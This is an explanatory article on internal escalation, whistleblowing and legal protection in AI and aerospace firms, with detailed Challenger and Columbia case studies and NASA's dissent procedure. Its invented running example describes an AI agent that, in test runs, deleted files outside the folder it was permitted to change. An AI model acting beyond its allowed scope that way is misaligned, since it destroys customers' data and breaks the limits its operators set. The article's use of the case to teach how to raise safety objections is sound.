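# Raising safety concerns inside AI and aerospace companies: internal escalation, whistleblowing and legal protection

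## What it means to raise a safety objection at work

Employees of companies that build aircraft, rockets or artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes conclude that a product is dangerous while their managers still plan to release it on schedule. Their options depend on the company's procedures, employment law, and whether any regulator has power over the product. The terms for these options overlap in everyday speech but differ in law, and an invented case helps show the differences.

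Hanna tests software at an AI company. Next Tuesday the company will release an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's computer without step-by-step instructions. In 3 of her last 200 test runs, the agent deleted files outside the folder it had permission to change, and nobody on the team knows why.

### The main terms

A *safety objection* is a claim that a product or decision carries an unacceptable risk of harm, made to someone who can change it. Hanna makes one when she tells the launch manager that the agent will destroy customers' files and that the release should wait until the team finds the cause. If she only mentions the deletions to a colleague over lunch, she has shared a worry but not raised an objection. *Escalation* is taking an objection to a higher or more independent decision maker inside the organisation. Hanna escalates if the manager refuses and she takes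 the same claim to his director, or to a safety team that does not report to him.

*Whistleblowing* means disclosing a suspected danger or violation outside the normal chain of command, whether inside or outside the company. Writers disagree about where it begins. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to business ethics, uses "internal reporting" for telling someone within the organisation and "external whistle blowing" for going to the press or a government agency. A narrower definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires the release of non-public information, as a moral protest, outside the normal channels. Hersh's definition in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (2001) is the most useful for engineers because it covers activities that people believe to be dangerous as well as illegal ones. This matters for Hanna, who has no evidence that anyone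 has broken a law. If whistleblowing includes disclosures inside the company, her call to a company hotline would be both escalation and whistleblowing, because the hotline is outside her chain of command. A letter to a regulator would be whistleblowing only.

A *protected disclosure* is a report whose content, recipient and author meet a statute's conditions, which makes it unlawful to punish the author for it. The conditions can be strict, as in the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill still pending in the US Congress in November 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". A company's failure to respond properly to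 a specific danger to public safety would count as an AI violation. Hanna is among the people whose reports the bill could protect. It is less clear whether a fault that deletes some customers' files is a danger to public safety, and a lawyer for the company would probably argue that it is not.

*Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. Most disputes are about whether the concern was the reason. An employer can cite poor performance or a breach of confidentiality, and the employee then has to show that raising the concern played a part.

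### Who sets the date

The chief executive and the head of sales, not Hanna, chose next Tuesday as the release date months ago. Since then they have promised the agent to customers, paid for advertising and given investors a revenue forecast that assumes that date. This creates *schedule pressure*, the pressure to approve or finish work by a date set for commercial reasons. By the final week, the finance department can calculate what a delay would cost, while the harm from releasing on time is still only a possibility.

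Launching on time can be cheaper for a company even when everybody accepts the engineer's estimate of the risk. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $2 million and give the team time to remove the fault, while launching on time carries a 5% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so waiting is cheaper for the company and its customers taken together. But if the company would pay for only 30% of the damage, its own expected loss is $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than the cost of the delay.

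More generally, if delay costs *D* and an accident has probability *p* and would cause damage *H*, delay is worthwhile for everyone together when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If the company bears a share *s* of the damage, delay is worthwhile for the company only when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. Hanna's knowledge is relevant to *p* and, to some extent, *H*, while lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity affect *s*. That is one reason an objection that fails inside a company may succeed outside it on the same facts.

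Hanna also knows things that the people who decide do not. She has watched the agent delete the files. The launch manager has read her summary along with thirty others, and the chief executive may have seen one line about "minor file-handling issues". But Hanna has never seen the customer contracts and cannot say what breaking them would cost. This division of work is defensible because somebody has to weigh one engineer's doubt against other engineers' confidence, and a company would release very little if any tester could stop any release. Still, it leaves the person who sees the danger most closely with no authority over it, as it did in 1986 when engineers at a NASA contractor argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger.

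### The routes, from the manager to the press

According to Ethical Systems, the great majority of employees who report a problem tell someone within the organisation and do not want to cause it bad publicity. They turn to the press or a government agency after the organisation has punished or discouraged internal reports and the practice has got worse. The routes below follow that order, which is common but not always required by law. With six days left, Hanna might reasonably use two or three routes at once.

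Telling her manager is the easiest first step and often the most effective. He can postpone the release, limit it to a few hundred customers, or ship the agent with file deletion switched off, and he can do any of these within days and without embarrassing anyone. The risks to her are mostly informal, such as a reputation for being difficult or duller assignments next quarter. A spoken objection also leaves no trace. If the agent later destroys a customer's records, she may be unable to show that she gave a warning, so a short email after the conversation is worth sending.

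Some organisations have a procedure for *formal dissent*, a recorded disagreement that a named superior must answer before the decision proceeds. The procedure does not give Hanna a veto, but it requires a particular person to sign a statement that the risk is acceptable, and people read test results more carefully when they must sign the conclusion. The record also protects her later, though everyone in the chain of command can see from it who objected.

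Hotline and safety office staff are not responsible for meeting the launch date. A safety office that controls the release criteria can hold the product back, but hotline staff can usually only open an inquiry or pass the report to someone else, and an inquiry may easily take longer than the week. Anonymity may also protect the caller less than it appears to. If only three people have seen the results of the 200 runs, the launch manager will soon guess which of them called.

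The board of directors is above all of these and can overrule or replace the chief executive. But boards meet infrequently and get most of their information from the executives whose decision Hanna wants to challenge. If she writes to a director over the chief executive's head, she will probably lose the trust of every manager in between. This route was changing at the largest AI companies at the end of 2026. In September, leading AI firms and the US administration had made a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA also reports that they promised to engage an outside auditor and set up a safety-monitoring team of their own before the end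 of December.

Hanna would need to know what the company permits her to share before talking even to an auditor. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly after signing the accord and accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers, reports that the researchers dispute the accusation and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

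A regulator with legal power over the product can stop the release whatever the company decides. If no regulator has that power, Hanna can still write to a legislator, who can question the company in public and propose a law, but is unlikely to do either by Tuesday. Writing to a regulator or a legislator may breach her confidentiality agreement unless a statute protects her disclosure. She may be dismissed and face a legal bill long before a court decides whether it is protected.

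Press coverage works by changing what customers, investors and recruits think of a company, which is sometimes enough even though a journalist has no power to order changes. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections and public criticism influence AI companies partly because the companies fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Wiblin is calling for more such pressure, so his favourable view of its record is an advocate's view. Legal protection is least dependable for Hanna if she goes to the press, because few whistleblower statutes list journalists as permitted recipients, and she cannot withdraw the story once it is published.

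### Aircraft need a certificate and AI models mostly do not

Suppose Hanna tests flight-control software for an aircraft manufacturer instead. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the aviation regulator must certify the design against written safety requirements. If her test results show that the software does not meet one of them, her objection can name the requirement. She does not have to persuade her manager that the risk is unacceptable, because the regulator decided that when it wrote the rule. A manager who overrules her is making a judgment about legal compliance as well as engineering. But a design can meet every requirement and still contain a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

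At the AI company she has much less to cite. The White House's June 2026 executive order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under its framework, developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The September accord also rests mainly on voluntary measures, and President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

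In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report violations of law and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. An aircraft engineer may need to show only that a fault is real. An AI engineer often also has to show that the fault is too dangerous to release, because her manager can accept that it exists and still launch.

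AI is nevertheless subject to some regulation. *United States*, Tam's survey of the emerging rules, lists several state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. These laws focus on disclosure, but Hanna can cite a published framework in her objection. If her company has publicly promised to test agents for unauthorised actions and resolve what it finds before release, she can object that Tuesday's launch breaks that promise.

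Federal practice may also be stricter than the written order. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals before Congress in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model, and they think this would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, AI companies do have an official to satisfy before a launch. This helps an engineer little until the official's standards are public, because she cannot cite a requirement she has never seen.

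### Leaving, speaking up or staying silent

Hanna can also resign, or say nothing. The standard account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or country. *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means staying and trying to put things right. Loyalty can lead a person to choose voice when someone less attached would leave.

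In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had generally assumed exit required no sacrifice except where loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. That assumption fits a customer who changes brands better than an employee. Hanna may lose unvested shares or a work visa by resigning, so she has a lot to lose whether she leaves or objects, which makes silence more attractive than the simple model implies.

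Hirschman also saw that attachment can delay voice. In writing about immigrants to the United States, he suggested that people who have sacrificed a lot to enter a country put off admitting doubts about it. Engineers who have worked for years to join a famous company may do the same, though he did not test this on them.

The quality of the evidence matters too. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Employees who had observed alleged wrongdoing were more likely to report it when their evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. The study concerned wrongdoing in general, and the association it found does not prove that better evidence causes people to speak up. Still, it suggests why a doubt before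 launch is hard to voice. Hanna, for example, has three odd results out of 200, no explanation for them, and no injured customer.

Resigning in public combines exit and voice. Hirschman remarked that the hippies of his day withdrew from society so spectacularly that they came closer to voice than earlier Americans who had simply moved away. A resignation letter in a newspaper is somewhat similar, and Wiblin counts on companies' fear of such departures. But Hirschman also described organisations in which voice was "fatally weakened" because the most valuable members had left. If Hanna and the two colleagues who saw the test results all resign on Monday, the embarrassment may lead the company to delay the agent's release. If it doesn't, the company will release the agent on Tuesday, and nobody left on the team will have seen it delete the files.

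## Stating a safety objection before a launch decision

A safety objection needs to state the expected harm, the evidence for it, and the condition on which the objector would agree to the launch, so that the recipient can answer yes or no. It also needs to be in writing and addressed to someone with the power to delay the launch, so that if the launch goes ahead, someone has decided that it should. Suppose Hanna is worried about deletions made by an AI agent that is due for release on Tuesday. If she tells the launch manager only that the agent makes her uneasy, he can thank her, agree that the deletions are odd, and release the agent on schedule without having refused her anything.

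The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger did most of this, but the launch went ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from most of the people who took part in the decision. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, a manager at the booster contractor, told the commission about a teleconference held the night before the launch. The warnings look clearer to readers who know the outcome than they did to the people on the call.

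### A memo that asked for a team

The shuttle launched on two solid-fuel boosters that Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made for NASA. Crews at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. Ignition bent the joint open slightly, so the rubber had to spring back against the metal within a fraction of a second. If the rubber was too slow, gas got past the first ring (*blow-by*) and could burn rubber away (*erosion*). If the second ring failed too, the flame would cut through the side of the booster.

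In January 1985 a shuttle flew after several days of unusual cold, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F. Engineers who took the boosters apart found that gas had passed the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. His colleague Arnold Thompson then squeezed a ring between two metal plates and pulled the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

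That April, on another flight, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and the gas eroded the second. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success would be "a jump ball" and the result could be loss of life. He asked Lund to dedicate a team to the problem.

Boisjoly had named the hazard, cited the evidence and written to someone with the power to act. But he had asked for a team, not a halt to flights, and he got one. The team first met officially on August 15, according to his account at the Online Ethics Center. He also writes there that his boss stamped the memo "company private" and that few people saw it before he read it to the commission.

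Four days after that meeting, Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seals. The company called for faster work on the erosion but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed their leak checks and met certain other requirements. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) argues that NASA's decision to keep flying weakened any objection the engineers could raise later. The engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the cause of the erosion was found. Because they had lost that argument in August, they could argue in January only about the temperature below which a launch was unsafe.

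### The night of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F at lift-off. McDonald, who was at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked the engineers in Utah to recommend a minimum temperature and to involve Lund, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". A first call at 5:45 p.m. left two managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, with different impressions. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into.

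The engineers were much clearer on the second call, which began at 8:45. Lund presented their conclusion that the shuttle should not fly with its O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

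Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, then challenged Thiokol's proposed 53°F minimum joint temperature. He argued that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Under such a rule, the shuttle might not fly until April. His concern about delays was reasonable, since a permanent rule would disrupt far more launches than a single postponement. However, NASA could have postponed this launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

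Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion in Utah lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president there, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went back to his photographs of the blackened grease, but each stopped when he saw he was persuading nobody. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice president then decided without polling the engineers.

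The managers had a technical case for launching. In tests, rings with 0.125 inches cut out of them had still sealed. The managers believed the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen before, and they expected the second ring to seal if the first did not. Mason and Lund remembered a calm review of the facts. When the call resumed at about 11:00, Kilminster read out this reasoning and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly told the commission that he had already given his view and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing their engineers.

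His silence made the disagreement easy to overlook. Kilminster signed a one-page fax recommending launch, and no similar document recorded that the engineers still objected. GlobalSpec reports that Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not "result in a catastrophe", but officials did not have to respond to what he wrote privately. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, asked what had happened. By his own account, Lucas saw the fax and heard from Reinartz that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous.

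The two officials above Marshall in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, never heard of the objection. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take it to them. Mulloy said the problem belonged at his level, and that the participants had resolved it there without breaking any launch rule. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known, although officials have a strong incentive to say so after a disaster. After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave dissenters a formal way to take objections above their managers.

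### Proving it safe or proving it unsafe

Lund later explained to the commission why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its managers were trying to prove that it was not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He said he did not notice the switch until days later.

Requiring engineers to prove that a launch is unsafe, rather than that it is safe, decides the outcome whenever the evidence is weak. Suppose everyone agrees that a 5% chance of losing the shuttle is too high, and the data fit any figure between 1% and 30%. The engineers cannot show that the risk is below 5% or that it is above 5%, so the shuttle stays on the ground if they must show the first and flies if they must show the second. Kilminster reported that the data were inconclusive, which under NASA's usual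 practice would have been a reason to wait.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that engineers could not prove the seals would fail from flights that had all returned safely. Every successful flight counted against the engineers' case, including those on which the seals had nearly failed.

Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Lund's account also relieves him of some of the blame. But a second contractor described the same shift for the same launch. Engineers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part that carries the crew), worried that ice on the pad might strike its heat-protection tiles. John Peller, Rockwell's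 vice president of engineering, said he had told NASA that "we cannot prove it is safe". NASA normally asked Rockwell to prove that a launch was safe.

The Rockwell case also shows that an objection without a clear request can fail to stop a launch. One of the company's managers told the launch meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. He did not ask Aldrich to stop the launch, and Aldrich understood the statement as a caution about a small extra risk. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger. The ice that concerned Rockwell did not cause the accident.

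McDonald may have had the strongest argument of the night, because it did not depend on proving that temperature affected the motor. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor for use between 40°F and 90°F, so launching at a temperature in the twenties would fall outside an existing limit. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, then about 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because such a large mass of propellant barely cools in a few hours of extreme cold. He made this argument to NASA's managers in Florida while his colleagues in Utah were off the line.

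### What the earlier flights showed about temperature

During the call, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later quantified it in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, using data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. For each flight, the data give the joint temperature and how many of the six primary O-rings in the field joints had erosion or blow-by (Hancock 2020, *Case Study*).

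Their model is a logistic regression, a standard way of relating a probability to a measured quantity:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *p* is the probability that any one ring suffers damage and *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of damage, and using its logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The constant *a* sets the general level of damage, and *b* is the change in the log-odds for each extra degree. The fitted values are *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%. Textbooks also use another version of the data, with different damage counts that lead to different coefficients. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares the two versions and concludes that the one used here matches the original sources.

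The commission gives Challenger's joint temperature as 31°F. At that temperature, the right-hand side is 5.085 − 0.1156 × 31 = 1.50, so *p* is 0.82 and the model predicts damage to 4.9 of the six rings. At 60°F, the right-hand side is −1.85, *p* is 0.14, and the model predicts 0.8 damaged rings.

Damage to the first O-ring does not destroy a shuttle if the second holds, so the chance of disaster is much lower than the chance of damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. By the previous section's reasoning about delay, waiting was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as postponing the launch.

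The engineers would have missed the temperature effect if they had looked only at flights with damage, as is natural when investigating damage. Seven of the 23 flights had damaged O-rings in the field joints. The flights at 53°F and 75°F each had two damaged rings. The other five, at 57°F, 58°F, 63°F, 70°F and 70°F, each had one. Fitting the same model to these seven flights alone gives an almost flat line.

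| Joint temperature | Predicted damaged rings, all 23 flights | Predicted damaged rings, 7 damaged flights only | Estimated chance of catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31°F | 4.9 of 6 | 1.2 of 6 | at least 13% |
| 60°F | 0.8 of 6 | 1.3 of 6 | about 2% |

The 16 undamaged flights all took place at 66°F or above. Including them makes the pattern visible without a statistical model. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. The commission printed both plots and concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between temperature and damage (quoted in *Examples and applications*).

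The estimate for 31°F is still rough. It extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one damaged ring to all six. Damage was more common on cold flights, and the pressure of NASA's pre-flight leak test does not by itself explain the difference. Junker (1998) points out that NASA had raised this pressure over the years, which could have caused more failures by itself, and the Rogers Commission found that the test blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. But the 15 flights tested at the final field-joint pressure included all four cold flights. Damage occurred on all four of them and on only two of the 11 warm flights.

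NASA might have resisted even a good calculation. Its former head of reliability told IEEE Spectrum that "statistics don't count for anything" (*The Challenger Disaster*, 1989).

### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* he argued that none of their 13 charts properly plotted damage against temperature and that they left out 92% of the temperature data. By his account, a single scatterplot of all the flights would have shown the danger so plainly that "no one would have dared" to launch. AskTog's *Tog on Software Design* states outright that Tufte's chart would have saved the crew.

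Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the data. They knew calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the relevant flights, 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at all the launches, but he received nothing. Even with those, he would have had to work out how long each shuttle had stood in what weather, because the rings could be colder than the air at launch. On the flight with 53°F rings, the air was 64°F.

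"Representation and Misrepresentation: Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger" argues that Tufte plotted the wrong thing. He scored general damage to the O-rings, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would fail to seal at all. They therefore compared the soot on two flights, which was black and extensive at 53°F but grey and slight at 75°F. The paper also accuses Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. This complaint may be overstated, because the commission's table lists a joint temperature for every flight.

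Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this reply, but his September request is a strong answer to the charge of incompetence. Tufte is right that the charts supported the conclusion poorly. When someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by, the engineers could only compare one flight with another. Tufte's scatterplot would have shown that warm flight among many undamaged ones, although nobody can know whether Mulloy would have given way. The engineers could at least have said in their objection that their evidence was incomplete. They had asked for the launch temperatures four months earlier, and without them nobody could claim to know that the cold was harmless.

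### Gradual acceptance and managers' choices

People at NASA and Thiokol had known about damaged rings for more than four years and kept launching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes this to the *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses alongside other views. People see a result they didn't expect, study it, find a reason to tolerate it, and then treat it as normal when judging the next one. In her account, people who were mostly following the rules arrived at a disaster through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

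Much of the commission's evidence fits this account. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After gas burned 0.053 inches into one in 1981, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In April 1985, the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the problem was dealt with, but waived it for every flight that followed. Aldrich later found that the booster project had not logged ring erosion because it did not consider it an anomaly, so the erosion was missing from the anomaly reports sent to his office.

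Other accounts focus more on particular managers' decisions. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials.

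Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the last evening. By January 1986 a damaged ring was familiar, but a launch at 31°F was not, and the engineers said so for two hours. Mason still chose to settle the question among four managers, and Reinartz did not raise it with his superiors. Vaughan's defenders can answer that both men were doing what they had done before other launches, and Mulloy did testify that he had followed the rules, though Aldrich disagreed with him about what they required. Whichever account is right, an engineer who objects before colleagues have grown used to the fault is more likely to succeed.

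### An objection Hanna could send

Hanna is in a better position on Wednesday than Boisjoly was, because she has six days and her own test results. The note below is invented, like the rest of her case. Its figure of 3,000 runs comes from a standard calculation. If the agent deleted files in 1 run out of 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no deletions in 3,000 runs.

> To the launch manager, copied to the head of safety testing: I object to releasing the agent on Tuesday in its present form. In 3 of my last 200 test runs, it deleted files outside the folder it had permission to change, and we don't know why. A customer could lose records that nobody can restore. All 3 deletions happened in the 40 runs where the folder was synced to a cloud drive. I looked for this pattern after the fact, so it may be chance. I have not tested shared office drives, which many customers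 use. I will agree to the release if we find the cause, fix it, and then complete 3,000 runs on synced folders without such a deletion, or if we release on Tuesday with file deletion switched off. If you find my evidence inconclusive, please treat that as a reason to wait, because we have not shown that the agent is safe on synced folders. Please tell me in writing by noon on Friday whether you accept either condition. If you decide to release without meeting either one, please give your reasons and send this note, with my disagreement, to whoever signs the final approval.

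## Using formal dissent and confidential reporting in aerospace

Aerospace engineers have two main ways to object without leaving the organisation: formal dissent and confidential reporting. Confidential reporting lets an employee describe a hazard to a safety office without colleagues learning who reported it. NASA's dissent procedure is easiest to understand through the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, when engineers asked for a photograph for days but did not get one.

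### Three requests for a photograph

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas came in through the hole and melted the wing from inside. All seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what people on the ground knew during the flight.

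Film analysts noticed the strike on the second day of the flight. It was larger than any they had seen before, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and three separate requests for its help began to move through NASA.

Bob Page, who chaired the film analysts, made the first request for images on January 17. According to Spaceflight Now, he asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request military images. Hale agreed to explore the idea and called a military representative on January 22. The second request began on January 21, when Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin of NASA what it would take to get pictures. Some of White's employees were assessing the damage. Austin phoned a Defense Department office but described his call as information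 gathering.

The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, made the third request the same day. Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, e-mailed his managers in the engineering department that without better images the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" another agency for help. During a mission, such a request would normally go through the mission's managers. Because Rocha's went through the engineering department, shuttle managers treated it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

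On January 22, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, about the calls to the military. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA then cancelled its request to the military about 90 minutes after making it, which ended all three attempts. Rocha's team took the cancellation as a final refusal of its own request, although Ham was partly responding to Hale's call.

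Ham has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted images. Notes obtained by the board also record her saying that nothing could be done about any damage the images revealed. During the flight, nobody studied whether that was true. NASA later did so for the board and found that, by working around the clock, it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by February 10. Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until February 15. The study assumed that NASA would find the hole within five days of launch and would risk launching a second crew with the same foam on the tank. A rescue was therefore far from certain, but the images could have been useful.

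A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. To prove that they needed the pictures, they would have had to show that the wing was badly damaged, but they wanted the pictures to find out whether it was. Managers were asking engineers to prove danger, as they had on the night before Challenger's launch.

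Rocha drafted another e-mail that afternoon. He called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and cited the instruction on NASA's safety posters to speak up if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day, Barbara Conte of mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again without definite data.

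The team finished its analysis without the images. It used Crater, a model that engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, to estimate the damage from a piece of foam of about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-protection tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. They told a manager on January 24 that large uncertainties remained but that they had not found a danger to the flight. He summarised their work orally for Ham's team, and the official minutes omitted the foam strike.

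By January 26, Rocha had accepted the conclusion too. The next day, a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety issue. They all said yes, although most of the structural engineers still wanted the pictures. Ham's team could fairly say that the engineers had cleared the shuttle to land, but the engineers had done so without the pictures they had asked for, and no manager had ever given them a reason for the refusal.

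### An authority with no schedule to meet

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but seldom questioned what they heard. When a colleague spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, about possibly getting military images of the shuttle, O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle got most of their money from the shuttle programme, which made it hard for them to act as independent advisers.

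The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate *technical authority*, a group of engineers with power over safety requirements who would report outside the project. They would set the technical standards, and only they could waive them. They would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for themselves that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

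The power to classify anomalies might have mattered for Columbia. In October 2002, foam had come off the same part of the tank and hit a booster. Shuttle managers had classified earlier foam losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status and kept flying. An independent engineer could have classified it as an anomaly without worrying about the next launch date. The power over waivers would have covered the launch constraint that Challenger's booster manager kept waiving.

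Even with independent funding, engineers can grow used to a fault, and reforms can weaken over time. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission intended NASA's headquarters safety office to be responsible for carrying out safety work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the office was responsible only for policy, advice, coordination and budgets.

### How a formal dissent works

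NASA (2020) sets out its dissent procedure in a governance handbook that was last revised in December 2023 and has a printed expiry date of January 2025. Anyone assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement, when a person judges that the decision is not in NASA's best interest and is important enough for higher management to review.

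Older training slides, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, help distinguish the second choice from the third. An engineer who thinks "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not have a dissent in this sense. Rocha in effect made the second choice when he did not send his e-mail, although nobody had asked him to choose.

A dissenter must explicitly ask NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through its formal dissent procedure. The two sides then jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The dissenter needs a clear rationale, and "vague or unyielding opposition" is not enough. Both sides present the case to the next level of management, which can include the programme's managers, the technical authority and the officials who run NASA's centres.

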